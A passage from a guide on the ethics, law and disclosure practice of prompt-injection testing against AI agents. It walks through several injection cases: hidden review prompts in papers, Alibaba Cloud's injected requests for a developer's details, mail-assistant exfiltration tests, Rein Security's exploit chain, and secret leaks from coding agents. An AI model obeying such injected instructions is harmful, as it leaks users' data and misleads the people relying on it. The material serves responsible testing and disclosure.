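Part of the argument is useful, because *The Menlo Report* asks ethics boards to judge a risk against those people meet in normal computer use. If agents often come across stray instructions, one more harmless canary adds little to their users' risk. This helps to meet the minimal-risk condition for a waiver of consent, but the users have still not volunteered, and it does not help a tester whose payload takes real data.

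### Four cases

A researcher might publish a page on her own website that tells any agent to add TEST-6120 to its summary. She breaks no platform's rules, cannot know whose agents will visit, and at worst leaves a puzzling word in someone's summary. Skipping consent seems acceptable, mainly because the payload is so mild. But she never sees the summaries. To check whether the injection worked, she could have the agent open a second page on her site, but her server would then record the visit, often with a network address that could help identify the user. Because this collects data about people through an action they did not request, she should take the plan to an ethics board. If the test does not require strangers' agents, she can put the page behind a password and invite volunteers to send theirs. Otherwise, a visible note on the page should tell human readers about the test and explain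 how to have a record deleted.

Hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts are a harder case. Some researchers who review papers for conferences hand the job to a chatbot. Authors have exploited this by hiding instructions in their papers telling it to write a favourable review, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) notes. The reviewer may have broken the rules by uploading the paper, but much of the harm falls on organisers who rely on the review and on honest authors competing for the same places. If letting an agent read a text meant accepting its instructions, authors who hide instructions could use the same defence, even though the people they harm had no agent reading anything.

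In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used prompt injection against reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers offered reviewers two policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed limited use. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submission, telling a model to put two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write the right pair by chance. Most of the leading models they tried shortly before the submission deadline followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

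The organisers checked every match by hand. They found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one such review at 0.0001. They removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers.

The reviewers had consented to the ban, but that is not the same as consenting to a hidden check. However, the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, the organisers were entitled to enforce their own rules, and the payload was only a pair of canaries. These facts make a fair case for the check as enforcement, but they would not by themselves justify a research study of reviewers, which would need its own consent or waiver. The weakest point is the penalty, because a co-author who had never used a chatbot for a review could lose the paper too. The instruction was also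 in papers that reviewers under the permissive policy were allowed to give to a model, although Agarwal and colleagues took no action against those reviewers.

In 2026 NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid similar instructions to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. The computer scientist Sören Auer told The Transmitter that he found one after converting a paper to another format. He assumed that the authors were cheating and at first rejected the paper, but changed his mind when he found another in a second paper. The organisers tell reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the authors, but this does not help an author whose reviewer never asks. Auer also objects that organisers who set such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports overwhelming support for it. Organisers could settle part of this disagreement in advance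 by asking reviewers whether they accept hidden checks in general, without revealing the wording.

Alibaba Cloud aimed its injections at agents that were using its own service. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (Khandelwal, The Hacker News, December 4, 2026) describes a developer whose agent was managing his cloud services through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries returned instructions to the agent instead of the normal answer. These requested the developer's login name, email address and network address, the location of his project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions. He sent none of this information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

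The developer found that the responses carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own address, so it was unlikely that someone else had altered them in transit. He had tested only his own machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company then confirmed it. On the Chinese platform Weibo, it described the instructions as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. This explanation is incomplete, because a single request could also produce the response. The company promised to stop sending prompts as countermeasures.

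The argument about public pages does not apply here, because the agent was using an account with a supplier, not visiting a stranger's page. A customer who sends a query expects an answer or an error message. The company may well have been entitled to block suspicious traffic, but it used the instructions to request the customer's details from the agent without asking the customer. It could have blocked the requests and written to him. A tester who runs her own service is in the same position and should use volunteers' agents instead of her customers'.

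The last case is a test message to a stranger's mail assistant. The tester needs the stranger's consent because she has singled him out and is trying to change something in his private mailbox, even though his address, like a web page, is open to anyone. She could ask him or run the test in her own mailbox, so she does not need a waiver of consent. A canary makes the message less harmful but does not remove the need for consent. His consent would not cover others involved, such as the mail provider. When Irarrázaval invited the public to attack his own mail assistant, Google still suspended the account.

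### People hired or invited to attack models

The people who carry out attacks need protection too. Some are employees or contractors, and others enter public contests such as Gray Swan's. *The Menlo Report* sets conditions for consent that a sign-up form can easily fail to meet. People have to understand the risks, be able to withdraw without penalty, and know what the organiser will do with their data.

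Disturbing material is the most obvious risk. In a jailbreak test, a person may spend hours trying to get a model to describe violence or sexual abuse, and has to read the result if the attempt succeeds. Prompt injection tests with invented bank statements are much milder, but a payload can also be written to produce prohibited content, and an agent with web access may retrieve any kind of material. Before people sign up, the organiser should tell them in plain language what kinds of material they may see, and let each person refuse some of them. Those who read the transcripts to judge whether attacks succeeded should get the same warning and choice, since they may see more of the material than any single attacker.

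The right to stop gives testers little protection if it is too hard to use. A contractor who earns money only for successful attacks loses pay when she abandons an upsetting task, so organisers should pay contractors for their time. A contest with prizes cannot do this as easily, but it can offer separate prizes for milder scenarios. An employee may find it hard to refuse a request from her manager, so she needs other work available and someone outside her team whom she can tell that she wants to stop. An organiser who expects distressing content should also arrange counselling in advance.

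Participants need to agree separately to how their submissions will be used, because consent to one use does not cover another. A successful attack can help a company repair its model, but the organiser can also use it to train other models, publish it in a dataset or sell access to it. Gray Swan, for instance, turned attacks from its contest into a benchmark. Contest rules should list such uses before anyone submits an attack, and state whether participants will receive credit and whether they may publish their own work.

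Submissions can also contain personal information, for example if a participant pastes in a real email to make an attack convincing. Organisers should provide invented data for participants to use and remove any real personal information before sharing the files. Withdrawal becomes harder with time, because an organiser can delete a submission from its records but cannot recall a published dataset or easily remove the effect of one example from a trained model. The consent form should therefore give the last date on which participants can withdraw their work.

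## Permission to test: law, terms of service and safe harbours

A tester needs permission from whoever controls the system, even if everyone the test affects has consented. An agent usually runs on systems that belong to several companies.

### Who can authorise a test

The operator of the commercial mail assistant can authorise a tester to attack the assistant, but it cannot waive the model provider's terms of use or permit her to flood the mail service with messages, because it controls only its own software.

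Likewise, a model provider that invites attacks on its model has not authorised attacks on the applications that other companies build with it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records that HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organisations, raised a version of this problem, in which the owner of an AI system may take part in a research programme while organisations running their own instances of the system do not.

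Testing with only the operator's permission can also disrupt the operator's service. The model provider sees attack text arriving under the operator's API key, and if it suspends the key, the assistant stops working for every customer. The tester should therefore ask the operator whether its contracts allow it to authorise the test. If they do not, she also needs the other company's permission, or a test that does not involve that company. She should get the answer in writing from someone with authority over the system, which an engineer may not have.

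A tester needs fewer permissions if she runs her own copy of the application, and fewest if she also runs the model on her own machine. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that much independent testing concentrates on Meta's downloadable Llama models, partly because researchers who use them have no account to lose. Downloaded models still come with a licence. Llama 2's ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

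### Computer-crime law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues warn that an AI developer could use it to sue a researcher for using a model in an unintended way, though they call the legal analysis of attacks on AI models complicated.

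In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The court left open whether a contract or policy can put something off limits without a technical barrier. On this reading, a tester who types an injection into a chat window she may use has a reasonable defence. Her defence is much weaker if the injection makes an agent open a stranger's files, because the agent is fetching files for her that are off limits to her.

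The Act also covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. An email that tells an agent to delete its user's files could fit that description, even though it contains only ordinary English.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, the researcher accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, works in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. A test with invented data in the tester's own accounts fits this definition well.

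The policy is less clear for AI research that is not about security. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI systems. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. An injection that leaks a bank statement clearly exploits a security flaw, but a jailbreak that produces insults may not. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue and a state can bring charges under its own law.

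### The 2024 copyright decision

Copyright law is relevant to testing because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers and industry groups requested one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. The Register of Copyrights recommended refusing it, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) confirms that the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all her recommendations.

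The refusal is a limited setback for testers, because the Register thought the exemption unnecessary. She found that Section 1201 probably did not cover the applicants' examples, which were getting round account requirements, rate limits and safeguards. On account requirements, most district courts have held that using a valid password without authorisation is not circumvention. Rate limits fall outside the statute because it concerns measures that require users to supply something, such as a password, rather than refrain from something. Getting round safeguards with a jailbreak prompt is probably not circumvention either, because the system appears to process it like any other prompt.

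The same reasoning probably covers an injected email, which a mail assistant reads as it reads the rest of the inbox. It may not cover a payload that makes an agent break through a login, since the Register said that hacking an authentication system could violate Section 1201. She also based her ruling on evidence mostly about online services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, and said expressly that she was not approving of researchers who break a platform's terms. The decision does not affect the CFAA or contracts.

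The Register concluded that the main obstacle to the research was the companies' control over their own platforms. One group of researchers had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main study because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension, which a copyright exemption would not have reversed.

The question can come up again. The U.S. Copyright Office invited petitions for new exemptions until August 24, 2026, and issued a notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. Exemptions renewed in this round will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

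### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends even more on authorisation. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and lacks consent from someone who does. The Act's definition of access includes altering and copying data, so even the calendar test could be an offence if the tester sent it to a stranger's assistant. The prosecution does not have to prove damage, and a wish to improve security is no defence.

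Security researchers have campaigned for years for a statutory defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who keep to certain safeguards. It can protect a tester only if Parliament has enacted it.

In the European Union, Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right", at least where the person breaches a security measure and the case is not minor. Access is without right if the owner has not authorised it or if national law does not permit it. The later NIS2 Directive requires each state to appoint a coordinator for reports of security flaws. Its preamble encourages states to issue guidelines on not prosecuting researchers, but does not itself give them legal protection.

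Legal protection for testers varies by country. Belgium has allowed security research without the owner's permission since 2023, provided the researcher means no harm, does no more than necessary and reports any flaw promptly. That law may not protect a Belgian tester whose message makes an agent act on a server in London.

### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

A test can be legal and still break a contract. In their terms of service, which users accept when opening an account, the leading AI companies commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A company can enforce these terms by suing, but closing the account is quicker. Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withhold most of the details to protect the people involved.

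The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who was repeatedly suspended by Midjourney after showing that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. According to the paper, such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and replacing an account is not trivial. The Copyright Office was not persuaded, noting that Southen had opened more accounts and finished his project. Most of the paper's other evidence that terms of service deter research comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. The paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out people who gave up, and nobody knows how much research the suspensions have prevented.

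Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily adopt a safe harbour with legal and technical halves. In the legal half, the company promises not to sue anyone for good-faith research within its published rules. It treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, makes no DMCA claim for bypassing its protections, and waives any terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company takes steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

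In return, the researcher tests only the systems in scope and avoids harming users or disrupting the service. She reports flaws promptly and keeps the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies. The company should not be the only judge of whether she kept to these rules. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that power when the paper appeared, which left researchers dependent on their goodwill.

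Under the technical half, the company promises reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, offers an appeal when it restricts an account, and restores the account if the restriction was a mistake. The paper suggests two ways to run this. Trusted institutions such as universities could vet researchers in advance and give them access through the institutions' own API keys, taking responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual and let an independent reviewer consider appeals under published criteria.

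People who test for prompt injection need protection from account suspension as well as from lawsuits. Even if a provider has promised not to sue, its automated monitor can detect the payload but has no access to the tester's written scope, so it may well suspend her account in the middle of a test that the company would have approved.

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the boundaries remained unclear. They also acknowledge that a company can voluntarily give up its own right to sue but cannot stop a criminal prosecution.

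### HackerOne's framework

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that organisations using its platform can adopt. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action against researchers, grant them a limited exemption from the terms of service, and support them if a third party makes a claim over authorised research. HackerOne's 2022 statement covers conventional security research, and the new one adds tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to get past its safeguards.

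HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guide for organisations, addresses the complaint that companies alone judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. Under the guide, the researcher and the organisation should try to agree and, if they cannot, look to accepted best practice. The organisation also cannot withdraw protection retroactively over a later disagreement. The guide does not name anyone to settle disputes, so a researcher may still end up arguing her case in court.

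HackerOne turns on the older statement by default for new programmes, but organisations have to opt in to the AI one. Adopters display a badge on their programme page, where testers can check for it. The announcement names no adopters. It ends with a list of HackerOne customers, including Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense, but these customers have not necessarily adopted the safe harbour.

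An organisation can adopt the statement for AI research and still leave its mail assistant off the list of systems open to testing, so a tester has to read both the statement and the list. The protection applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If the operator of the mail assistant adopts the statement, the model provider and the mail service can still sue the tester, and the operator has promised only to support the tester if they do. HackerOne's announcement follows the legal half of the earlier proposal much more closely than the technical half. An exemption from terms of service should help a researcher who appeals against a ban, but the announcement contains no commitment to hear appeals or keep accounts open.

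The terms of the code-hosting company GitHub's bounty programme give researchers some protection from lawsuits by third parties. GitHub may pass the substance of a report to an affected company only after telling the researcher and getting that company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It shares her name only with her written permission. These terms cannot bind a company that discovers the test by itself.

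### What AI companies' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, offer evidence of how much of this protection exists in practice. They examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, drawn from product lists by the market analyst Gartner, by searching bug bounty platforms, the companies' websites and the standard file in which a site names its security contact. Their data run to August 2025.

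They found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and about 16% accepted reports without paying. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned flaws specific to AI. Two-thirds of those 48 offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the companies whose policies did not mention AI. In total, roughly 54 companies, or one in five of the sample, offered a safe harbour, but a general safe harbour may not cover attacks on a model.

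Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies placed each kind of flaw in or out of scope. These are some of their results.

| Flaw named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
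| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Policies that mentioned prompt injection tended to accept reports of it, but at most ten of 264 companies expressly invited them. The others may still have accepted such reports. Piao and colleagues classed 115 companies as silent, meaning they accepted reports in general but had not updated their policies for AI. One of these, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

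Companies were most willing to accept a report of a flaw when their policy described the flaw's result. If a policy doesn't mention prompt injection, a tester should therefore check whether it covers what her attack achieves, such as access to another customer's data. If it does, she can reasonably ask the company for permission, but the policy's wording is weak grounds for starting before the company answers.

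The reasons for exclusion also affect how she designs the test. Eight companies excluded flaws without a demonstrable impact, and five excluded results that nobody could reproduce. A stray calendar entry may be excluded for both reasons. A report is much harder to dismiss if it shows an invented bank statement arriving in a second mailbox and gives the success rate across 30 attempts. Because the statement is invented, the test exposes nobody's data.

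Some of the study's dates may be wrong. It gives both March and June 2020 as the month when the software company Asana listed prompt injection as an eligible flaw, more than two years before Willison named the problem. The study's counts do not depend on this date, but the date casts some doubt on its account of when companies began to deal with prompt injection.

### The rules at four large companies

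OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all accepted reports about their models in some form, but organised and rewarded them differently. The table draws mainly on Piao and colleagues. The details of Anthropic's terms come from CyberScoop, and those of OpenAI's safe harbour come from Longpre and colleagues.

| Company | How it handled AI flaws | What this meant for a prompt injection test |
|---|---|---|
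| OpenAI | Sent model problems to a separate channel without rewards, arguing that it could not fix them directly; its safe harbour named model vulnerability research | A bounty was likelier for a flaw in the product around the model than for an odd response |
| Anthropic | Invited reports on model safety and extended its bounty to attacks on safeguards; its disclosure policy allowed only the minimum needed to prove a flaw | One arrival of a canary should be enough, and taking real data would break the rules |
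| Google | Ran a separate programme for abuse of its products and excluded jailbreaks, partly because they affect only the user's own session | An injection that reaches another user's account falls outside that reason for exclusion |
| Microsoft | Published a severity scale for AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the study | The tester should check which effects the scale counts as serious before choosing a payload |

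Google's reasoning is also useful elsewhere. An indirect injection usually has a victim other than the person who wrote it, and bounty programmes exist for such flaws. One company in the study accepted some reports only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. To show this safely, a tester needs two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim.

These positions date from August 2025 or earlier, and companies revise them often. More than 15 changed their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025. A tester should read the rules on the day she starts and keep a dated copy, in case the company later disputes what it allowed. She should also check whether an agent's outside tools are in scope, because a bounty for the agent may not cover them.

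### Would a safe harbour shelter attackers?

Criminals could try to exploit safe harbours. Someone caught stealing data through an agent could claim to be a researcher, and a company that has promised to tolerate attacks may be slower to respond. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct and applies only to people who can later justify their actions. A thief who took real data and reported nothing has broken the rules and can still be sued or prosecuted. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) adds that a company can verify whether a researcher followed the rules.

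This reply is convincing for the legal half. A company sues after the event, when it can examine its logs, and the lack of a promise not to sue is unlikely to have stopped a serious criminal. But the claim about verification is too strong. The company can tell from its logs which systems a tester attacked and whose data she reached, but not whether she sold the method to someone before reporting it.

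The reply works less well for the technical half, because a company suspends accounts to stop ongoing harm, and leaving a suspicious account open while it investigates gives a thief more time. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers. Their two mechanisms carry different risks. Vetting in advance lets known people work without interruption, but it favours researchers with university backing, and someone could steal or misuse a vetted key. An appeals process gives an attacker almost nothing, because the account stays closed until a reviewer decides, but an honest researcher may lose a week. For most prompt injection tests, the appeals process seems better, since a tester using invented data can wait.

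A tester can also make her good faith easy to check. If she uses only her own accounts, with canaries and a scope statement written beforehand, the records of her test will look very different from those of a theft. She can also give the company her account names and test dates in advance, if it allows this. A criminal could imitate these precautions, but if he followed them consistently, he couldn't steal the data he wanted.

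A policy without any safe harbour also has a drawback. Longpre and colleagues point out that the threat of a ban most affects people who obey rules, so it discourages them from studying weaknesses that attackers are already using.

### Rein Security and the retailer's assistant

In March 2026 the security company Rein Security tested a large retailer's shopping assistant while it was serving real customers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes the work as independent research and mentions no permission from the retailer. According to Rein, its researchers started with indirect prompt injection and eventually ran code in the environment behind the assistant. They used the public mobile app and needed no special access.

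Rein says it changed no production systems, saw no user data beyond its own session and did not deliberately disrupt the service. It reported the flaws on March 13, the day after finding them. It published its account on July 16 and said the flaws remained. It did not name the retailer, "for legal reasons". All of this is Rein's version, and the retailer's is not public.

More than one company had a say in whether the test could go ahead. The app sent requests to the retailer's servers, which used a major cloud provider's AI search service. The retailer could have authorised an attack on its assistant, but an attack that ran code on the cloud provider's machines would have needed that provider's agreement too. Rein also reports finding Google Maps keys in the app's traffic. Finding a key does not give anyone permission to use it, and testing what it gave access to would have involved Google.

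Rein ran the app in an emulator, a simulated phone running on a computer. The emulator protected the researchers' side of the test and let them see the traffic clearly, but the app still connected to real servers, so the emulator was no substitute for a sandbox.

The retailer let the public use its app to search and compare products, and it is hard to argue that this permission included running code on the servers behind it. Under *Van Buren*, those servers look like an off-limits area. Under the British Act, the researchers would have needed consent from someone entitled to control access, and a public search box is poor evidence of that. In Belgium, they would also have had to show that they did no more than necessary.

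The Justice Department's policy might still protect Rein from federal charges. By its own account, the company took care to avoid harm and reported the flaws quickly. It also wanted to show that filters on a model's input and output are not enough, a conclusion that may help its business. A commercial motive does not rule out good faith, but a critic could cite the word "solely" in the department's definition. The policy would not stop the retailer or the cloud provider from suing.

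If the retailer had adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour and put the assistant in scope, it would have promised not to sue Rein and to give support against claims by others. The cloud provider could still have brought such a claim.

The researchers would have been better protected if they had first obtained the retailer's written permission and confirmed with it what the cloud provider allowed. They could then have shown the injection on the live app with a harmless marker, and tried to run code only on a separate copy of the system, if the retailer would supply one. If the retailer refused all testing, they could have built their own assistant with the same weakness. That would have supported their general point about filters but could not have shown that this retailer's customers were at risk.

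## Reporting a finding to those who can act on it

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the people who can fix it, and publishing it after an agreed delay. The delay gives a company time to protect its users, and the prospect of publication discourages it from delaying the fix. Rein Security roughly followed this process with the retailer's assistant, although by its account the flaws were still there when it published. The practice developed around conventional software, where engineers can usually reproduce a flaw, repair it and declare it closed, but all three steps are harder with prompt injection.

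### From report to publication

Suppose the tester has shown that a stranger's email can make the commercial mail assistant forward her invented bank statement. She first sends the operator a private report. Finding the right address can be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic. She may also need to report one finding to many vendors, because products built on similar models share weaknesses. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of prompt injection against email agents, contacted 67 vendors.

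The operator should then acknowledge the report, so that the tester knows a person has read it. Only 22 of the 67 vendors did.

Next, the operator's engineers try to reproduce the result. A conventional flaw tends to behave the same way every time, but an injection that works on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so an honest engineer could conclude that there is nothing to fix. She would need 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. GitHub first dismissed a report about its coding agent as a known issue it "could not reproduce", then later paid the researcher $500, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

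Developers fix conventional software by changing the code, and users can check the version number to see whether they have the fix. An operator can respond to an injection much faster by blocking the reported wording, but another wording may still work. The operator may also change the model or its instructions on its own servers, where no version number marks the repair. The tester should ask what changed, then repeat the test with the original message and with several rewordings that seek the same result. If the original message succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts before the fix and in none of 30 afterwards, something has clearly changed for that message. If it had succeeded only 5% of the time, it would have a 21% chance of failing 30 times in a row even without a fix.

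The tester keeps the details private under an embargo until the fix is ready. When several vendors share the weakness, they need a common publication date, because a vendor that publishes early exposes the customers of vendors that are still working on a fix.

Finally, both sides publish. The company issues an advisory that tells users what to do, and the flaw may receive a CVE ID, its number in a public catalogue of software flaws. Companies do not always do this for AI agents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid for reports of the weakness that GitHub had dismissed, but none of them issued an advisory or a CVE ID. Anthropic had rated the weakness 9.4 out of 10 for severity and added a note to its documentation, which customers who had already set up the agent had little reason to reread.

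A flaw can receive a CVE ID before anyone fixes it. The email agent study obtained 16 CVE IDs, but the flaws were still unfixed when it was published, so the researchers withheld the IDs to avoid pointing attackers to the affected products.

### Flaws in products and weaknesses in models

Who the tester should tell depends on whether the harm comes from how one product handles permissions or from a general weakness of models. To find out which, the tester can assume that the model obeys every injected instruction and ask whether conventional code could still have prevented the harm. The mail assistant, for example, could have asked its user before writing to a new address, and the operator can add that check whichever model the assistant uses.

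A developer can fix flaws of this kind with a software update. Claude Code GitHub Action runs Anthropic's coding agent inside software projects on GitHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a researcher known as RyotaK told Anthropic in January about a flaw that let an outsider take over public projects that used the product. Anthropic fixed the main problem within four days and strengthened the product further over the spring. Version 1.0.94 includes these fixes. Microsoft (2026) found that the same product could expose a project's credentials, and Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code.

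Suppose an email makes the assistant leave an urgent message out of its summary. A permission check would not help, because summarising mail is the assistant's job. The failure happens because the model follows text it should only read. The model's developer can make this rarer but cannot patch it.

| Finding | Whom to tell | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends mail to a new address without asking its user | The operator | Require approval, or limit the permitted addresses |
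| A mail tool that many assistants share ignores the limits an operator sets | The tool's maintainers, and operators known to use it | Release a corrected version and install it |
| The model drops a message from a summary because an email told it to | The model's developer and the operator | Train the model on similar cases; warn users not to rely on summaries alone |
| The same injection works on models from several developers | Each developer, or an independent coordinator | Share examples and agree on a publication date |

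Companies and researchers often disagree about which kind of problem a finding represents. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, led to 15 reports. Vendors fixed two of the flaws and gave them CVE IDs, but called some of the others intended behaviour. Their security rules largely excluded attacks that begin with an action by the user. The researchers replied that people use these agents for just such actions, including searching the web and downloading code repositories. The test of assuming that the model will obey the attacker supports the researchers wherever a permission check could have stopped the damage, though a vendor may still decide that the check would make its agent too tiresome to use.

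A tester who finds a weakness shared by several companies can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC staff review the report, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors and can issue CVE IDs and public notes, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposed a similar centre for AI.

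FLARE-AI, the free reporting tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built after their survey, could reduce the paperwork. The reporter fills in one form and chooses its recipients, such as developers, coordinators and public incident databases. But in July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the tool as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so a tester who used it then still had to check that her report had arrived.

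### What a useful report contains

The engineers who receive a report need enough detail to repeat the test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and where the tester is located, which can determine which laws apply. Claude, for example, runs on Anthropic's website, through its API and inside other companies' products, and it may behave differently in each. Most of the forms in the survey asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

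A report on the mail assistant might contain the following, with invented results.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Product and model | The assistant's version, the model's exact name and version if the product displays them, the app or website used, the country, and the date and time of each run |
| Settings | Which tools, memory features and approval screens were on; a new conversation for every run |
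| Input | The user's request, word for word, with the test email in a separate file |
| Result | The statement arrived in the second mailbox in 11 of 30 runs, or 37%; the true rate probably lies between 22% and 54% |
| Control | Ten runs with an ordinary email; no canary appeared |
| Harmless proof | Logs showing the arrival of TEST-9052 and TEST-9053, and a statement that all the data was invented |
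| Consequence | Anyone who can email the user may be able to obtain his confidential mail, without any action from him beyond asking for a summary |
| Cause, as far as known | The assistant sent mail to a new address without approval |
| Others affected | Any other products in which the tester has confirmed the problem, and whom she has told |
| Publication | The date she proposes, and whether any details are already public |

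The number of runs matters as much as the number of successes. A single screenshot shows that the injection worked once, but engineers who fail to repeat it cannot tell whether they have the wrong settings or are just unlucky. Logs of failed runs also help. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) reports sending providers records of prompts and responses labelled by experiment, with an explanation of the mechanism, and making full transcripts available to affected providers so that engineers could rerun the same cases after a repair.

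A report is more urgent if details of the flaw are already public, because attackers may be using them. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, only the forms of CERT/CC and Google's bounty programme included a question about this, so the tester should mention any public disclosure even when the form has no field for it.

An agent may also read her report, since some companies use one to sort incoming messages, and a payload in the body could trigger it. She should therefore send the email as a clearly labelled attachment, with a canary in place of anything harmful. She should never include it in a public bug report.

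### Two repairs that left a weakness behind

In January 2026 the security company Miggo published a flaw it had found in Gemini, Google's assistant. The Hacker News reports that an outsider could send someone a calendar invitation and obtain details of that person's private meetings once the person asked Gemini about their schedule. Miggo had told Google privately, and according to SecurityWeek, Google confirmed and addressed the flaw before Miggo went public.

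The disclosure itself worked well. But another company, SafeBreach, had reported attacks on Gemini through calendar invitations in February 2025, and Google had responded by improving its detection of injections and strengthening its protection for sensitive actions, according to Hackread's *New Promptware Attack Hijacks User's Gemini AI Via Google Calendar Invite*. Miggo still got a similar result less than a year later. Dataconomy (2026) reports that Google has since added further measures against such attacks. Because Gemini runs on Google's servers, its users received these repairs automatically, but they have no version number to check and no easy way to tell how broad the repairs are.

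Novee Security's findings show the same difficulty in a product with version numbers. Elad Meged, an engineer at the company, repeatedly found ways to obtain secrets from the workflow in which Anthropic runs its coding agent on its own public repository. He told Help Net Security, in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, that Anthropic fixed each problem he reported and paid him every time. Each fix closed one hole but showed him where to look next. By the last round, he could still recover secrets, and the attack had become harder to detect.

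In Meged's view, the actual flaw is that one part of the agent's software approves an action as safe and later parts rely on that approval when it no longer holds. He regards prompt injection as only the means of delivering the attack. He found versions of this flaw in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged disclosed the findings in late July and presented the full details at the Black Hat security conference in August.

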